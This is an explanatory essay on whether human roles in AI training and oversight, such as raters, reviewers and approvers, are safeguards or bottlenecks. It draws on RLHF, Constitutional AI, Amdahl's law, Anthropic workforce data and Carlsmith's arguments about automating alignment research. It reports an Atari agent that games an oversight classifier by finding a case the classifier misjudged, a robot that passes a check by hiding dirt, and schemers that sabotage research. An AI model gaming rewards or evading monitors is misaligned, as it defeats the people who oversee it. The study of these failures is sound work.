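# Is human involvement in AI training and oversight a safeguard or a bottleneck?

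## What human presence is, and the two ways of valuing it

People take part in building and using AI at many points. They label data, choose the better of a model's answers, approve or block actions, read model-written code, and decide which research to pursue. All of this takes time and attention, and AI systems now produce text, code and experiments much faster than anyone can read them. AI companies, and the regulators who have written human oversight into law, therefore have a practical reason to ask whether human involvement is worth the time and attention it takes.

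Two statements from autumn 2026 show the two sides of the dispute. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that even non-technical staff at the company, which develops the Claude models, would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents wrote. It concludes that human attention is now "the bottleneck for agent output". A few weeks earlier, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had responded on Substack to a chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs. Narayanan expects people to go on limiting the pace even after AI can do every task that someone can specify. He wrote that this "human bottleneck is a good thing" because it keeps people in control.

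Both sides agree that people are slower than agents and that a process that waits for people runs at their pace, but they dispute whether the waiting achieves anything. A bottleneck is a problem only for someone who wants more output, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the workforce study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents matter little to Anthropic's business, then so do the delays from waiting for people.

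Companies and their critics do not fall neatly on opposite sides of this dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will hold back AI development once people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. It also warns that people may lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors without human involvement, known as a closed loop. Narayanan wants enough points in the whole process where people can step in, rather than a person on every task.

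### How developers train a model, and where people come in

A model is a program made up of a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Nobody writes the program line by line. Instead, training adjusts the weights until the output improves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images or other material. The model then learns the patterns in that material during pre-training, which takes weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

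Post-training shapes the base model for use. Part of it is further training on chosen examples, such as a large set of medical scans. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which each output the model produces receives a score, called a reward. The training procedure then shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model isn't given the reason an output scored well, so a great deal depends on where the score comes from.

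In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Raters typically compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The reward model then scores far more outputs than the raters compared, and no person ever sees most of them. A verifiable reward comes from a program, which might run code against tests or compare a solution with a known answer, so developers use it mainly for mathematics and coding. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of raters. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as highly labour-intensive, though artificially generated data is making it less so.

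People are also involved after training, and this is where agents have changed their role most. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with few or no instructions in between. When asked about a software fault, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who returns after 45 minutes has to reconstruct a long trail of plans, commands and edits, whereas a chatbot user has one answer to judge.

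### Presence, oversight, control and responsibility

Human presence means that a person takes part in training, checking or directing an AI system and can affect the result. It covers a contractor who ranks answers for a reward model, a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis before acting on it, and an engineer who picks the next experiment.

Oversight is narrower than human presence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), the word usually refers more specifically to staff who watch a system while it runs. A contractor who ranks answers to train a model is present in its making but does not oversee it.

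Oversight is also deliberate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, treats it as a safety layer that somebody has to design. Human presence, by contrast, can arise by accident. Suppose a researcher reruns an experiment for her own purposes and notices that the model has found a way to cheat the scoring. She has changed the outcome, though nobody gave her the job of checking. A company that hands her experiments to an agent may lose a check that was never in its oversight plans.

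Control concerns whether the system responds to what people want. A team that can watch a system go wrong but has no working way to stop it has a kind of oversight but no control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for "meaningful" control: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

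Responsibility means having to answer for the result afterwards. It can fall on someone who was never present, such as the head of a hospital that bought a faulty diagnostic tool. A data labeller who was present will seldom have to account for what a model does two years later.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three phrases to describe a person's position relative to an automated system. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot continue until she acts, as when an agent waits for approval before deleting a folder. She is *on the loop* when the system runs by itself but she watches it and can step in. People are *out of the loop* when the system runs and nobody can intervene in time. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists another position, the human in command, which usually means a person who decides whether and how to use the system.

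Researchers use "the loop" in different senses. Mitchell and colleagues apply "human in the loop" to any active human role in a system's operation, including labelling data, because the phrase comes from aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Automation researchers also describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which an operator is still at the controls, and may even approve every step, but has lost track of what the system is doing.

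*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control the strongest kind but also the slowest, and adds that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the more radical claim that a system can have a person in the loop and still have no human oversight. It defines a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor operations consciously and to intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. This is an on-the-loop role, and it does not include being a required link in the chain of decisions. The distinction matters legally because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and a signature on every case would not by itself meet that standard.

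An approver who reads each request and turns down the bad ones is an overseer under this definition because she is ready and able to intervene. She would be one even if the system did not wait for her. The loop phrases describe only where a person stands in relation to the system, not what she does there.

### Effective and nominal presence

Presence is nominal when an organisation has assigned someone to check but that person lacks the attention, knowledge, time or authority to change the outcome. A coding agent's user is nominally present if she receives one approval request after another and by the fortieth is clicking "yes" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". Effective presence can look more relaxed. For example, a developer lets the agent run without approving each step, but follows what it is doing and stops it when it starts to rewrite the wrong part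 of the program.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that many users move towards the second pattern with practice. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that good oversight does not require approving every action, only "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That is a reasonable inference, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look. Users who stop approving steps in advance have more occasion to interrupt, however closely they are watching. Some interruptions also have little to do with catching faults. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too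 much. None of these figures measures how many faults users missed.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a proposal that effective oversight requires a person to have causal power (she can change the result), epistemic access (she can find out what is going on), self-control (she can govern her own conduct) and fitting intentions (she wants the oversight to succeed). The approver at her fortieth request has causal power, since a "no" would stop the agent, but she can no longer keep her attention on the task. A junior reviewer whose objections nobody heeds may be attentive but lacks causal power. A reviewer whose employer counts closed cases may lack fitting intentions and let a decision through even though she understands perfectly well that it is faulty. This is presumably why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* asks that overriding a system should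 not harm a person's career.

Organisations can also have reasons to prefer nominal human presence. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a regulation that exempted systems in which a human played a role, which rewarded firms for saying a system had a "human in the loop" without giving more detail. On its own, the phrase is best read as a claim that a person has been assigned to the system.

The distinction matters for the larger dispute because evidence of rubber-stamping supports either removing the reviewer, on the grounds that she was catching nothing, or doing the opposite and giving her the time and authority she lacked. The right remedy depends partly on what else she was contributing.

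### Human attention as a scarce training input

The view that human attention should be used sparingly is older than AI agents. An influential early statement of it is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with Chris Olah and colleagues. It describes five practical research problems, including scalable oversight. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's work might be how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the results in detail for hours, but nobody can do that for every training attempt. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the dirt.

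The paper turned this into a formal problem in which a learner sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance on all of them counts. The learner has to make the most of these few judgements, for instance by learning to predict them from signals that are easier to obtain. RLHF fits this description because it uses a reward model in place of absent raters.

Scalable oversight has since come to mean supervising AI well when human attention is limited or when people cannot judge the work unaided. The second problem differs from a shortage of attention. If a reviewer cannot tell whether a security fix is sound, ten more hours studying it unaided may not help.

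In the 2016 framing, a person is a source of accurate but expensive scores, so getting the same performance from fewer scores is a gain in efficiency, just as using less electricity would be. This is a sensible and productive way to pose an engineering problem, but it leaves out anything else a person contributes. This omission persists. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers of AI agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the system's quality.

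### Seven things a person may supply

A fuller account of what people contribute has at least seven entries.

1. A signal of what people want: a rater who prefers one answer to another conveys something about human wishes that developers could not have written down as a rule.
2. An independent check: a reviewer may catch a fault because she does not make the same mistakes as the model.
3. A veto: a person with the authority to refuse can stop an action before it takes effect.
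4. Delay: a process that waits for people leaves time in which somebody may notice that it is going wrong.
5. Understanding: people who do the work, or follow it closely, learn how the system behaves and can draw on that knowledge when it fails.
6. The power to refuse cooperation: a project that depends on many people's labour cannot go ahead if enough of them withhold it.
7. Someone who answers for the result: a particular person can explain a decision and bear the consequences of a bad one.

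These can occur separately in practice. The tired approver provides no check, yet the agent still waits for her click, and her name is on the record if something goes wrong. A rater working for a contractor provides a signal of what people want but can't veto how anyone uses it. A veto and a refusal to cooperate can both halt a project, but a procedure has to grant the veto, while employees can walk out without anybody's permission.

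It is more useful to ask which of the seven remain when a model replaces a person than to ask the coarser question of whether a model can do the reviewer's job. A model that accurately predicts raters' choices can reasonably replace the signal they gave. But accuracy matters much less when a workforce's ability to refuse, or a person's liability for a decision, is at stake.

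## The case for removing people

Supporters of removing people from AI development can grant that raters, reviewers and approvers have done useful work. Their complaint is that this work has become the slowest part of a process whose other parts keep getting faster. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human attention grows more slowly than AI output. A company can double the number of agents it runs by renting more computing power, whereas new staff take months to hire and train, and nobody learns to read twice as fast each year.
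2. Human attention therefore limits progress.
3. Models can do the same job as well as the people who do it now.
4. Replacing people with models therefore loses nothing.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about growth, though a shortage of chips or electricity could falsify it by holding AI output down. Anthropic considers that possibility in *When AI builds itself* and thinks it unlikely. The inference from slow growth to a limit on progress is more doubtful. It fails if the need for attention does not rise with output, for instance because a reviewer can safely sample one change in a hundred, or if something else, such as the time experiments take, is slower still. A company could test the inference by dropping a review step and measuring whether finished, working results arrive sooner. The claim that models do the job as well as people can also be tested. It would be false if people caught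 a set of faults that models missed on the same work.

The case for removing people is only partly empirical, because a model can match a reviewer's verdicts without having her veto or her liability for the result.

### The cost of watching every action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) estimated how much human attention oversight requires in *Trial without Error*, years before AI agents came into common use. They asked how a system that learns by trial and error could avoid ever making a disastrous error. Reinforcement learning alone cannot achieve this, because the learner has to try a bad action, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid it.

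Their solution was to put a person between the learning agent and its environment. At each step she saw the current state and the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, she sent a safe one in its place, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded all her decisions and trained an image-recognition network, called the Blocker, to imitate them. Once the Blocker did well on examples held back from its training, it replaced her permanently.

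Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games, with two of the authors as overseers. Losing a game harms nobody, so they chose something in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer watched every frame of the slowed-down game, for about four hours in Pong and four and a half in the other two. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

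Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped agents it had not encountered in training, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. For simple dangers, then, half a day of human attention was enough to provide lasting protection, as advocates of replacing people would expect.

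The picture changed when the researchers calculated what harder problems would cost. Their formula for the overseer's total time is:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs for training, and ρ is the number of observations the person must view for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because an untrained agent attempts the forbidden action so often. After the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. An overseer who started with such an agent would need 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop watching, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every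 ledge it could fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

Human labels take more time to collect as the system becomes safer, because the overseer spends nearly all her time watching safe behavior. Saunders and colleagues suggested several remedies, such as deliberately seeking out catastrophes early on, or calling the overseer only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. The second remedy saves a great deal of time, but it needs a program that decides when to call her and never overlooks a new kind of danger.

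In Road Runner, the Blocker eventually failed as a replacement for human oversight. An agent could score more points by dying at a precise moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

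The researchers found out what had happened by watching videos of the agent. They then searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight, but never reached zero.

The Blocker was a tiny network by today's standards, and a current model would probably recognise a death in the corner of the screen. But a current model could still face the underlying problem. The Blocker was judged ready to replace the person because it matched her decisions on cases from early in training. The agent kept changing after that, and it earned more points whenever it reached a case the Blocker got wrong. A good score on old cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can take over a check permanently.

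### Human attention at Anthropic

Saunders and colleagues extrapolated from games, but Wilmers and colleagues measured the shortage of attention in a working company. Agents at Anthropic began working more hours than employees in March 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, and by August they worked six hours for every human hour. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the study.

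These ratios depend heavily on how the company counted. Park explains that the agent hours cover only interactive sessions, which an employee starts personally, and exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. They add up the time of every subagent, a helper that another agent starts. The human hours are the number of employees times 40 hours a week. If one agent splits a task among ten helpers for an hour, the count rises by at least ten hours, however little the helpers achieve. The ratio is a fair measure of how much activity there is to supervise, but it doesn't show that agents did six times as much useful work.

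About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. This is the most direct evidence that people set the pace, though it too may have a harmless explanation. Someone who opens five sessions and keeps only one running at a time will produce 80% waiting, even if no important work is late.

Some of the waiting may also come from poor coordination. One engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for help with trivial matters as urgently as with serious ones. Hochstein thinks this happens because agents lack a good model of what the engineer is doing and when to interrupt. Sorting requests better would relieve part of the bottleneck without removing anyone, and employees are already building agents to do it. Such "meta-work", which also includes monitoring agents and writing plans for them, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, according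 to an automatic classification of 2,000 chat summaries.

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading a week of one person's agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and converted the models' output at three words for every four tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is intermediate work. But 250 words a minute is a pace for easy prose, and checking code for a subtle fault takes far longer. Complete human review is therefore impossible in engineering, but the estimates don't show how much review is enough.

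The study also offers evidence on whether agents do the work as well as people. The number of commits (saved changes to code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose after adoption. It also compared agent-written and human-written code by the same person in the same month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often colleagues later deleted or reversed it. That is good evidence that having agents write code does little harm to quality. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, the company tripled in size within a year, and it has not published the raw data. The quality measures also count only faults that somebody noticed, so if people read agents' code less closely than their own, it could contain more faults without appearing worse.

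People no longer put most of their effort into writing code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and in that quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. It predicts that review will become the next constraint if people move from writing code to reviewing it and cannot keep up.

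Anthropic has added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it goes in. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic presents this as Claude catching what excellent engineers had missed. The result is a strong reason to add a model to the review but a much weaker reason to remove people, because the test used only bugs that people had missed. The bugs that people caught in time never caused an incident, so the test could not measure how many of those the model would have let through.

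### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering makes the bottleneck argument precise. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them, so the remainder sets a ceiling on the whole. The same holds for a project in which agents do one part and people another. If h is the share of the original time that people take, and agents make everything else s times faster, then:

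overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Take a project of 100 hours in which human work accounts for 10 hours and stays at human speed:

| Speed-up of the other 90 hours | Total time | Overall speed-up | Share of time that is human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 9 times | 20 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 90 times | 11 hours | 9.1 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 10 hours | 10 | 100% |

The whole project can never become more than ten times faster. The pressure to remove people grows even when they work no more slowly than before, because halving the human part saves a larger share of the time, as the last column shows. It would save 5% at the start but 45% in the third row. If waiting for people took up 80% of a project, as it does in Anthropic's sessions, infinitely fast agents would make the project only 1.25 times faster, while halving the wait would make it 1.67 times faster.

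Dario Amodei has used the same arithmetic to make a more hopeful point. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that, when people do only a tenth of a job, that tenth "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and multiplies their productivity by ten. An employee who once spent four hours a week on decisions can now spend forty on them and direct ten times as much work, but no more than that.

The law makes two assumptions that often fail for human oversight. The first is that the human share of the work is fixed, although it may vary widely between kinds of work. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the workforce study, found in earlier research that AI brought the largest gains on complex tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), these are also the tasks that most need human oversight, so the human share may be largest where agents have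 most to offer. The second assumption is that other work has to wait for the human share. A person who reads an agent's results while it carries on with the next step adds nothing to the total time unless she has to stop it.

Amdahl's law also does not measure whether the human hours were useful. It assumes the project delivers the same result without them, so it shows how much time removing people would save only if models do their work equally well. Suppose the 10 human hours are a review, and skipping it leaves a one-in-five chance of a fault that takes 100 hours to repair. Skipping the review would save 10 hours but add an average of 20 hours of repairs.

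### Research without researchers

The best-known evidence that models can do AI safety research is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

In the original version of the problem, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the weak model labels a set of examples, mistakes included, and the strong model trains on those labels. Its score then usually falls between two reference points, the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. The measure of success is the share of this gap that the method recovers:

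performance gap recovered = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. In the example, those results would mean scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working ordinary hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had perhaps ten times as much working time. This hardly counts against the agents, because their advantage is that they can work many hours cheaply.

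There are better reasons to be careful with the result. Anthropic reports that it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that matter in practice. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents could get a numerical score at any time, so they could find out whether an idea worked without asking anyone. But that score relied on human judgement at the start, and most research questions do not come with one. The 2023 work also cautions about the problem itself, since strong models have already seen a lot of human-level performance in pre-training, and good behaviour may therefore be easier to draw out of them here than from a system well beyond human ability.

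*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) supports a similar conclusion with a larger human comparison group. It describes agents that looked for training methods to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a single idea, so the study compared the agents' best proposals with people's first attempts. The methods were scored on benchmarks fixed in advance, and the study contrasts its tasks with ones that are hard to supervise, where people may miss an automated researcher's errors.

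Models are getting better at choosing what to work on, which is a separate skill from carrying out the work. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when an employee had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the employee's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the employee went wrong, the 64% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would choose better overall.

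In everyday use, people and AI still divide the work fairly clearly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. The evidence for replacing people is therefore strong where someone has already defined success and a program can measure it, but much weaker for deciding what success should mean.

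### The safety version of the argument

The arguments so far have rested on speed and cost, which a cautious person might be willing to give up. She should be more troubled by the argument that slow human work is itself a danger. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI helps to build still more capable AI and another in which it helps people to make AI safe. If the first loop runs on fast machine labour while safety research depends on "slow, scarce humans", safety falls behind, which Carlsmith calls a recipe for disaster.

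Suppose that capability research needs people for 5% of its original time and safety research for 50%. By Amdahl's law, automating the rest could make capability research up to 20 times faster but safety research at most twice as fast. Requiring human work only in safety research would widen this gap, even if every human check were excellent.

Carlsmith says the argument does not hold if making AI safe turns out to need only a little work, or if developers hold back capability research for long enough. He thinks a sustained slowdown would be hard to achieve and advises against counting on it. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely match or exceed the best human experts at every intellectual task in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

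The main reply is that alignment research is harder to evaluate than the research it has to keep up with. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. A lot of capability research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and proofs can show that a claim is wrong, and he is fairly optimistic about automating this work. But some alignment research is conceptual, closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future. People can do little more than think about whether its arguments are right, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement in such fields.

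If so, automation will tend to help capability research first, because agents need a measurable goal. Removing people from conceptual safety research would produce more papers, but it might not make anyone safer without a reliable way to tell good papers from bad. Agreement among several automated studies would not settle whether a finding is right if the studies share the same mistakes. The problem is worse if a model is scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers to gain power. Such a model could sabotage the research or withhold good ideas, so people would have to check its work more strictly than that of an honest but fallible model.

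Carlsmith's first answer is that evaluation problems will also slow down the automation of other fields, including capability research, and companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. He admits that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less. His second, more practical answer is to begin with the safety research that experiments or proofs can check, then use large amounts of it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, automated researchers could test methods for detecting a scheming model.

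He also separates automating alignment research from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. People could let an automated process run, evaluate its work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. They would not slow the research as long as things went well, but this arrangement depends on their recognising problems, and in conceptual research they have little besides their own judgement to go on.

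## From human labels to AI feedback

Post-training involves judging which of a model's answers are better. For years, developers have been shifting this work from people to other models, which now do much of it. Researchers have compared human and AI judges directly, so this is one of the best-tested cases of replacing a person with a model.

At first, researchers only wanted to reduce the human time that training required. An agent that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was closer to a goal described in a sentence or two. A reward model trained on their choices scored the rest, so the contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated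 robotics task took 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or under an hour of work, and the Atari games took up to five hours. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to express as a formula.

The timing of the feedback mattered as well as the amount. People kept supplying comparisons throughout training, which stopped the agents from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues built in the same year received no new feedback after its overseer left, and the Road Runner agent eventually found a weakness in it.

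Even this modest amount of human work soon seemed a burden. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the 5,500 human judgements in Christiano and colleagues' larger experiments "a large number" and proposes training a model to estimate them.

### One request, four training methods

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The example shows how the judge changes from one training method to the next.

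In RLHF, the chatbot writes two answers to a request, such as one for help breaking into someone else's wifi. One answer might recommend an app, while the other declines and explains that breaking into a network invades the owner's privacy. A rater picks the better answer according to her instructions. Developers use her choice and tens of thousands of others to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's later answers to the wifi request.

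Anthropic's Constitutional AI begins with a model that people have trained only to be helpful. In Bai and colleagues' example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The developers then use a standard instruction to have the same model identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After another instruction, it rewrites the answer to advise against the hack. The developers collect many such revisions and train a base model on them. This newly trained model then writes pairs of answers, and a feedback model receives each pair as a multiple-choice question with a written principle for choosing between them, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The feedback model's choices replace the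 human rater's, and training continues as in RLHF.

A developer can collect AI feedback without a constitution by asking an existing model which answer is better, with or without detailed guidelines. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed the model each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reduced the guidance to a phrase such as "best for humanity". Its judging model first wrote its own answer, then used it as a reference for criticising the others.

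A verifiable reward wouldn't work for the wifi request, since no simple program can distinguish a good refusal from a preachy one. It would work if a user asked for a script to check whether her own password was easy to guess, because a program could run the script on a list of weak and strong passwords and count the correct results. For questions without a checkable answer, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. A rubric for the wifi request might require the chatbot to decline and suggest a lawful way to get online. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where verifiable rewards don't work.

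| Method | What judges the answers | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Raters compare some pairs, then a reward model scores new answers | The comparisons and the raters' instructions |
| Constitutional AI | A model compares pairs using written principles, then a reward model scores new answers | The principles, worked examples, many of the prompts and, in the 2022 version, all comparisons for helpfulness |
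| General AI feedback | A model compares pairs or marks answers directly | The question put to the model, sometimes with guidelines and examples |
| Verifiable reward | A program | The choice of tasks, and the tests or correct answers |
| Rubric | A model applies a list of criteria | The criteria |

### What changes in the mathematics

Two formulas describe RLHF and most AI feedback. The first trains the reward model. Take two answers, A and B, to the same request. The reward model gives them the scores r(A) and r(B), and p is the labeller's probability that A is better. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the labelled pairs:

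loss = −p × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference between scores into a probability. A rater who picks A sets p to 1, so only the first half of the formula remains. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0.5, her choice has a probability of 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. To reduce the loss, training raises the score of the answer she chose relative to the other.

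The second formula trains the language model itself. It maximises the average of this quantity over the answers the model gives:

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The number β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely loses 0.3 points of reward. The penalty makes the model less likely to move to strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

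Replacing the human labeller with a model changes only the term p. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the textbook's title, describes this as replacing the human comparison probability with an AI proxy. One rater's choice sets p to 0 or 1, whereas a feedback model can give a value in between, such as 0.6.

A different p can reverse what the language model learns. If the reward model fits the labels perfectly and training finds the best balance between reward and drift, the two formulas together give:

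π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and the drift penalty's weight, β, is 0.5. If people prefer A 90% of the time, the trained model will give A 81 times as often as B. If a feedback model instead estimates that people prefer A only 40% of the time, the trained model will give B more than twice as often as A. The drift penalty limits how much the model changes, but it cannot correct the feedback model's reversed preference.

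Verifiable rewards and rubrics don't use p or the first formula. They replace r(y) in the second formula with the test result or the rubric score. Lee and colleagues also tried a form of AI feedback that works this way, in which a model scores each new answer from 1 to 10.

### What Anthropic automated and what it left to people

Bai and colleagues wanted to see how far they could reduce human input, and for judgements of harm they reduced it to 16 principles and a few worked examples. But their reward model also had to learn about helpfulness, and for that they used 135,296 comparisons made by people. These were about 43% of the total, and the other 182,831 were comparisons for harmlessness made by a model. Crowdworkers had also written 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

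People also tested the finished models, in more than 18,000 comparisons, and found the model trained with AI feedback more harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm. Part of the difference probably comes from a change in the raters' instructions. Anthropic had originally asked raters to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive replies like "I can't answer that". In the new tests, it told raters to prefer an answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless, so the model trained on human labels was tested on a different standard from the one it had learned.

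This makes the experiment a poor comparison of human and AI judges, but it shows a practical advantage of written principles. A developer who wants human raters to reward something different has to pay for new labels, whereas with Constitutional AI she can edit a principle and have a model relabel everything.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback more directly. They trained small language models with either human or AI preferences and asked people to judge the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the AI-trained model to the starting model 71% of the time, and the human-trained model 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators showed no clear preference when they compared the two trained models with each other.

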